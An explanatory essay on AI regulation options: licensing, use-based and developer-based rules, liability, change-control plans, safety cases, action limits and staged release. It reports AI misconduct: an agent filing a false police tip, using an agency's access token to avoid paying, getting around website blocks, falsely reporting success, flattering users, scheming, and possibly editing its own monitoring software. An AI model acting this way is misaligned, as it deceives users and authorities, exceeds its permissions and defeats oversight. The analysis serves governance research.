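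In July, the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, promised that "There will not be an FDA for AI". Yet a few weeks earlier the government had intervened to make Anthropic withdraw the latest version of its Mythos model and to pause an OpenAI launch, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). By October, Conner (2026) had described the administration's framework as "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. The government had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. A secret system can stop a dangerous release, but it does little to build the shared expertise that AI Now credits to the FDA.

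### Regulating use

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) would by default apply existing laws to AI within each industry. Wang and Barocas (2025) make the most detailed case for this approach in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*. If a program only ranks job applicants, they note, a regulator can check it for discrimination. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories and draft legal documents, which raise quite different concerns.

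These uses mainly share technical features, such as the model's size and training compute. Wang and Barocas argue that rules based on these features cover a great deal but achieve little, because the features are poor guides to harm. Companies can also get around technical rules. After the EU regulated crops made with one genetic technique, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be just as risky as the regulated ones.

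Wang and Barocas would also look outside the AI industry for places to prevent harm. Someone who designs a biological weapon with a model's help still needs materials and a laboratory, so suppliers that screen their customers can stop an attacker regardless of which model gave the advice.

Regulating a model's use works poorly against harms that no user chose. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that regulating users makes little sense as a way to stop a model from deceiving or blackmailing them. Users usually can't detect such a tendency, let alone correct it.

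Use-based rules can also be burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that a business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm selects who sees the advertisement. A narrower definition was possible, so the example is stronger evidence against that bill than against use-based rules in general.

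Wang and Barocas accept an exception for severe and plausible risks that come from the technology itself. Lawmakers could then regulate models directly if rules about use wouldn't work and the benefits exceeded the costs. Their examples of catastrophic harm include losing control of advanced AI. The exception answers the objection for the worst cases, but not for lesser harms such as Claude's false murder tip, which didn't result from anyone deciding to mislead the police.

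### Regulating the developer

Anton Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* argues that product rules, whether they apply to models or uses, miss three problems. An autonomous agent may do things that neither its user nor its developer intended, so it is hard to say who is responsible. Some harms come from many products combined. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, reviewing the first iPhone would not have prevented that damage. Product rules also tend not to cover models that a company uses only internally.

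The point about internal use is the most convincing, because it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers the 2026 break-ins. The point about autonomy is weaker, because lawmakers could make a company responsible for at least some agents, as Britain has done for self-driving cars.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, propose regulating large AI developers as companies. They compare these developers to banks, which regulators supervise as a whole because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A pill, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. An AI developer is more like a bank because it keeps changing and running its models after release.

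Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced, general-purpose AI. They prefer this to a compute threshold because spending is easier for officials to track and because small models can be surprisingly capable. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and coding in 2024, but its training probably used far less than 10²⁶ calculations.

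This approach also spares regulators from deciding when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company has the same duties whether it retrains a model, adds a tool or combines several models. Regulators could also examine risks that arise outside any model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

A developer might try to escape the rules by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already deal with this trick in other industries, and that it would be obvious among so few developers. If much smaller companies eventually build dangerous models, they think rules for the leading developers would still be necessary, but admit that they have no very good solution for everyone else.

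### Finding bad behavior in one model

Regulating a company doesn't automatically reveal when one of its models is misbehaving. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could report regularly on any dangerous tendencies they find, including in models still in training, and on the tests they used. Developers would also report major decisions between these regular reports and publish an up-to-date specification covering every public model.

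This would have helped little with GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it would have had no result to report, and it might not have considered the update a major decision. A published specification could have helped outsiders identify the fault, but only after release.

A duty to report bad findings could also discourage companies from looking for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this concern about laws that would apply only to developers whose models have dangerous properties. Their own proposal reduces the problem by requiring developers to describe their tests even if they found nothing. But a regulator would need considerable expertise to notice that an important test was missing.

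Bank regulators look beyond what banks choose to investigate. According to Carpenter and Ezell, they receive hundreds or thousands of indicators about each bank every quarter, and US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. AI regulators wouldn't need that many people for a handful of developers, but they would need enough to run their own tests and inspect records of what models have done. Developer-based regulation would then include much of the testing that supporters of approval want, without requiring permission for every release.

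In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the AI industry and the Trump administration might agree on a regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers. Such a body might recruit experts more easily than a government agency. But the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that regulators who depend on industry expertise can come to serve the industry's interests, and a body that developers funded and helped run would be especially vulnerable to this.

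### Making companies pay for harm

Courts can order companies to compensate victims without first approving a model or classifying its uses. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey argues that product liability is especially valuable while regulators such as the FDA shift their attention from reviewing products before sale to monitoring them afterwards. The threat of lawsuits discourages careless design, and the cases reveal information that regulators can use. Liability also suits products that change, because a court can consider the version that caused the harm even if no regulator reviewed it.

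The main objection concerns strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Leicht, drawing on an argument by Dean Ball, says this rule could stop companies from releasing useful agents. Developers can't predict exactly what an agent will do, so they may be unable to remove the risk, and a court doesn't reduce the damages on the grounds that the agent helped other people.

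Suppose a medical chatbot prevents $50 million of harm a year and causes $10 million. If its maker earns only $8 million a year from it and has to pay for all the harm it causes, the company will withdraw it, and society will lose $40 million a year. This happens because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the company for it.

This is a good argument against making developers pay for every harm, but a weaker one against product liability in general. When a plaintiff in the United States claims that a product's design was defective, courts often weigh the design's risks against its benefits and ask whether a safer alternative was practical. The chatbot's maker might win if no reasonable change would have prevented the mistake.

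Proving who caused the harm may be a bigger obstacle. Wang and Barocas explain that the supplier of a component is usually liable only if the component was defective or the supplier was closely involved in building it into the product. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the fault may lie in the model, in the instructions another company wrote, or in how the two interact. Wang and Barocas expect such cases to be expensive because courts can't easily separate the adapted model into its original parts.

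Lawsuits also require a victim with enough at stake to sue. The false tip in Philadelphia caused little measurable damage, and few users would sue over a few days of flattery. At the other extreme, a catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay.

### Giving agents a duty to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a standard for the conduct of AI agents themselves. They argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when users order them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Human officials can refuse illegal orders, and replacing them with agents that always obeyed would remove this protection. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating individual laws into code. The new proposal covers a much wider range of rules because modern language models can read the laws themselves.

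O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents. These duties could apply even when nobody requested the illegal act, as when Claude used a state agency's access token to avoid paying for data. But an agent has no money to pay a fine, so any penalty would have to fall on a person or company, and the duty would work mainly as a design standard for developers. It would not cover harmful behavior that is legal, such as flattery. An agent could also misjudge an ambiguous law.

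Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), think that existing software and law can largely control AI agents. For example, when an agent books a flight, the airline's software can reject an invalid request or an unauthorized payment. They want people to remain responsible for what agents do, and oppose treating agents as legal persons.

Their argument is strong for ordinary purchases, where both sides have reliable systems and a record of the transaction. It is weaker for an agent that looks for ways around restrictions, as Claude did on several websites. The Philadelphia police form accepted a false statement because the software had no way to check it. Existing law would also have to settle whether the user, the company that deployed the agent or the model's developer is responsible for an act that none of them authorized.

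The two proposals are partly compatible, because a government could hold people responsible for their agents and also require developers to show that the agents refuse illegal orders. A regulator could test for these refusals before an agent harms anyone, which is usually too early for a court to act.

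## What would change control for a general-purpose model involve?

The developer of a general-purpose model would have to compare its behavior before and after each update, keep its safety argument current, limit what its agents can do, and release new versions gradually. Researchers have tested parts of this, mostly on small models answering questions with a fixed set of answers. The methods work much worse in open conversation, and some stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights.

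### A change plan for an assistant

A pre-agreed plan for a model could use the FDA's format of listing each change with a test and a passing score. The hypothetical plan below is for an assistant that answers questions and uses software tools. The baseline is the version the regulator examined, and the developer keeps a copy.

| Part of the plan | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Updates the developer may make | Training on newer programming examples; corrected facts; a shorter system prompt |
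| Updates that need a new review | A tool that spends money; a new base model; a looser filter on medical answers |
| Pass mark for acting beyond instructions | When something blocks a task, the agent gets around the block no more often than the baseline did |
| Pass mark for deception | The agent falsely reports success in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| Pass mark for flattery | The model agrees with a user's false statement at most 1 percentage point more often than the baseline did |

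Comparing every version with the same baseline guards against bio-creep, but showing that a version is within a 1-point margin takes a lot of testing. Suppose the baseline agrees with false statements in 4% of conversations, and the developer tests each version on 1,000 separate conversations. The margin of error on the difference is then about 1.4 points, which is more than the 1 point allowed, so a new version would fail even if it scored the same as the baseline. With 10,000 conversations each, the margin of error falls to just under half a point, and the new version passes if its measured rate is no more than about half a point higher than the baseline's.

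As with medical devices, an update should pass only with evidence that any loss is within the margin, not just because no harm was detected. This matters even more when an update must pass on many kinds of task at once. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* reports that, in a simulation with 32 groups of cases, requiring only that no harm be detected led to the release of a harmful update in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% under the stricter rule.

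Stricter rules for approving updates require more data, especially if a developer tries many candidate updates. In a small experiment with software that reads handwritten digits, the stricter rules rejected every update, including some that raised average accuracy, because the test set had only about 36 examples of each digit.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the human labeling needed to test an update by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. Where both give the same answer, the update can't have made it worse. If they disagree on fewer than 1% of inputs, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 1 point, and nobody has to check any answers. In the paper's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed without any human labels. Harmless updates with more disagreement needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labeled randomly chosen inputs.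 However, the largest language model tested had only 1.4 billion parameters, and the theory doesn't cover conversations whose quality someone has to judge.

### Does an update change only what it should?

A plan that permits training on medical questions implies that answers to legal questions will stay much the same. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested this assumption on models with up to 72 billion parameters. In their method, the developer states before training which inputs an update should affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of that statement, so that nobody can change the scope later to fit the results. The developer then runs the old and new models on the same questions and counts how many answers outside the scope changed.

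Only about 7% to 36% of the changes caused by standard updates to a subject or a rule fell within the stated scope. One medical update changed 22.1% of answers to medical questions but also 9.9% of answers to other questions. Accuracy outside medicine hardly changed, because about as many answers became wrong as became right, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the change.

Another update taught a model to file science and technology news under "Business". Business was always option C in the training examples, so the model partly learned to pick C. It changed 21.8% of its answers to other questions, mostly to C. Shuffling the options reduced this to 7.9%, and also training the model to keep its old answers on a sample of ordinary questions reduced it to 1.8%. The model still learned the new filing rule. Usama and Qadir could then show with 775 unlabeled questions that the update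 had changed no more than 5% of answers outside its scope.

The method failed for open-ended chat. Processing the same prompts in different-sized batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses, so no update could pass even a 10% limit. Small permitted changes also add up. If each update may change up to 5% of the answers outside its scope, 20 updates could together change all of them.

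Retraining adds another uncertainty, because the same procedure can produce a good model on one run and a bad one on the next. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) repeatedly trained a model to detect made-up answers, changing only the random starting conditions. Most runs scored about 97%, but about one in five missed the required score. They also surveyed the public documentation of 300 fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use) and found none that reported how often training failed. A change plan should therefore require a test of every new version as well as approval of the training method.

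### What 30,000 clean tests prove

The hypothetical plan allows false reports of success in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. By the 3/*n* rule used for road testing, the developer would need about 30,000 tasks without a false report to show with 95% confidence that the assistant meets this limit, which is feasible for an automated test. But if people use the assistant 100 million times a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 still means 10,000 false reports a day. To show that there is no more than one a day, the developer would need about 300 million tasks without a false report.

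The grader also has to recognize each false report. If it catches only 80% of them, 30,000 apparently clean tasks show only that the rate of false reports is below about 1 in 8,000. The evidence would be even weaker if the model recognized that it was being tested and behaved better because of it.

Change plans work for medical devices because each device has a defined task and a measurable outcome. A general-purpose model meets that condition for some functions, such as sorting documents or writing code that must pass a test, but not for open conversation, where people may disagree about whether an answer is tactful or flattering. A plan for conversation could still rule out common failures, but not rare ones.

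### A safety case with expiry dates

A safety case combines the test results with other evidence, such as how well human reviewers catch mistakes. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain that in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, a safety case starts during a system's development and continues until its retirement. The safety of an aircraft engine, for example, depends on careful decisions throughout its design as well as on test flights without a crash. They criticize much of the work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for relying mainly on the argument that a finished model showed no dangerous behavior in tests.

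The criticism is fair, but a developer can predict less about a model from careful training decisions than an engine designer can predict about an engine from careful design decisions. The business-news update shows that a sensible training set can teach a model something nobody intended. Developers will therefore have to rely more on tests to make the case for a model, and test results can quickly go out of date.

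Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes attaching three things to each piece of evidence: the exact configuration tested, an expiry date, and a list of what the evidence depends on. A change then triggers a review of only the affected claims. An agent that handles office purchases might have these entries:

| Claim | Evidence | Changes that would require a new test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't spend more than $1,000 a day | Tests of the limit in the payment service | A change to that service, or a second way to pay |
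| The agent asks before deleting files | 5,000 test tasks | New weights, a new system prompt or a new file tool |
| Staff notice bad purchases | A trial with planted mistakes | More purchases for each person to check |

The configuration includes weights and prompts, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) adds filters, document retrieval, and the routing of requests between models. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) points out that evidence can also go out of date without any failed test, for instance when an outside tool changes. Srivastava's method addresses these problems in theory, but nobody has yet tested whether it leads to better decisions.

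Keeping a safety case current would be hard for a model that changes every few weeks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles including too much incoming evidence and no shared standards for updating the argument automatically. A developer could use AI to write the updates, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that the result may look coherent without anyone understanding it. They suggest testing whether the person who approves a system can explain the argument, make predictions from it and challenge it. They haven't tried these tests on real decision-makers.

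Barrett and colleagues also worked through an example in which a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They considered the risk of scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims. The company might discover a problem only after the agent's code is running in robots that customers own. It also needs a safety case for the underlying model, which model developers don't currently supply to their customers.

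A safety case for a self-driving vehicle covers stated roads, speeds and weather, and an authority can refuse approval if the case is weak. The robotics company could define its agent's job almost as clearly. The developer of the underlying model can't do the same for every customer, and in most places it doesn't need approval to release an update.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Like hard blocks on trading orders, limits on an agent's actions don't require anyone to predict its behavior, but they have to be enforced outside the model. An instruction such as "never refund more than $100" can fail after an update or a clever prompt, whereas a payment service that rejects larger refunds works the same way whatever the model writes. Srivastava recommends listing every action an agent can take and enforcing each limit this way. The list would also include limits on how many actions the agent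 can take in a given period, so that a single fault can't spread far.

If the purchasing agent could spend up to $200 at a time, it could still buy $5,000 of equipment in 25 purchases, so the company also needs a daily limit. With a limit of $1,000 a day, the payment service would stop the agent after five $200 purchases. Permissions can also cover actions that don't involve spending. If the company lets the agent submit forms only on its suppliers' websites, the agent can't send a false tip to the police.

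Irreversible steps need extra protection. A company could require a person's approval before an AI agent signs a contract, but reviewers who approve 200 requests a day may stop reading them. Making an action reversible is often better. For example, an email system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a file system can keep deleted files for a month.

Developers can also limit how an agent changes. The screening program that Akhtyamov simulated could alter one threshold or clause at a time, or replace one check with another from a fixed library, but it could not change its model's weights. Every proposed change was logged before use and could be undone by restoring the previous version. A lender could describe all these possible changes in its first assessment under the EU AI Act, which may spare it a new assessment for each one.

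Limiting the program to a fixed set of changes meant it couldn't learn anything that its instructions and checks couldn't express. In the hardest version of one task, the approval test also blocked the correct change in half of the runs, because it allowed no more than 0.5% of previously correct decisions to become wrong. Raising the limit to 1% solved the problem. The design also doesn't protect against a supplier replacing the underlying model. For that case, *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent immediately and restoring it only after it passes its tests again. A hospital or bank would need another way to do the agent's work in the meantime.

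Returning to an earlier version of a model doesn't undo what the faulty version did, such as sending emails. Notes that the faulty version saved in memory can also influence its replacement. A complete rollback therefore has to include the memory, and the developer needs a record of the faulty version's actions so that people can repair the damage.

Trading controls work because every order passes through a broker's systems before it reaches the market. Agents that spend money or use company accounts pass through similar checkpoints. An agent that can browse the open web and run its own code may find a way around them, so such controls can work for general-purpose AI only where someone has closed the other routes.

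### Staged release and incident reports

A developer can limit the harm from an undetected fault by giving a new version to a few users first. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what conditions would lead the developer to continue or reverse a release. It would apply the same process to new prompts, tools and memory rules, with stricter checks for agents that can do more damage.

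If 1% of the assistant's 100 million daily uses went to the new version, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses would appear about 100 times on the first day instead of 10,000 times. If monitoring caught one case in 50, the developer would find about two. The developer would learn from a million real uses, compared with 30,000 tests, but those users would face some risk.

The developer still has to measure the right thing. OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o with a small group and might have caught the problem if it had also checked how often the model agreed with false statements.

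Incident reports can then improve later tests. After an agent sends a false tip, for example, the developer can add similar forms to the tests that every future version must pass. A regulator could also ask for the number of uses so that it could calculate an incident rate, which NHTSA's crash reports don't allow.

Crash reporting depends on visible events and on companies that regulators can identify and penalize. California can also withdraw a company's permit to operate. The main model developers are easy to identify, but few need a license, and much of the harm is hard to see. For example, a user who makes a bad decision after weeks of flattery from a model may never connect the decision to the flattery.

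### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download and run them. The developer can release a corrected version but can't make people use it, and usually can't see what the model does on other people's computers. It therefore can't recall the model, roll it back or do most incident monitoring.

A change plan could cover the developer's own new versions but not changes others make. Usama and Qadir examined ten publicly available fine-tuned versions of two open-weight models. The fine-tuned versions answered 6% to 14% of questions differently from the originals, while overall accuracy moved by at most 1.7 percentage points. One version adapted for Russian answered 14.1% of English questions differently.

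Because release is irreversible, a regulator would have reason to set stricter standards beforehand and to test how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards. After release, the main controls would fall on companies that build products with the model, and on payment services and other systems that an agent has to use. These controls would do little to stop someone from privately running an altered model to get dangerous advice.

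Open weights do solve the problem of a supplier replacing the model. A device maker can keep the same version for as long as it likes and rerun old tests on exactly that version.

### Models used only inside the developer

A check at release doesn't cover internal use or testing, so the developer could apply its change plan when it first gives a model internet access, lets it run unattended, or allows it to alter important software. An internal safety case would also cover training and testing, consistent with Feakins and colleagues' view that the safety argument should begin during development.

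Limits on a model's actions are easiest to apply during testing, because the developer controls the computers, accounts and network connections. An independent check of those connections before each test would have been a simple precaution against the setup errors that contributed to Anthropic's 2026 break-ins.

Independent evidence is harder to get for a general-purpose model. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that AI systems may help produce the evidence people use to judge them. If a coding agent writes the software that monitors it, a mistake or deliberate change in that software could hide the agent's misconduct. A developer could stop agents from editing the monitoring software and keep the logs where no agent can change them. A regulator would still need access to those logs, since a model used only inside the company has no customers who might notice and report a fault.
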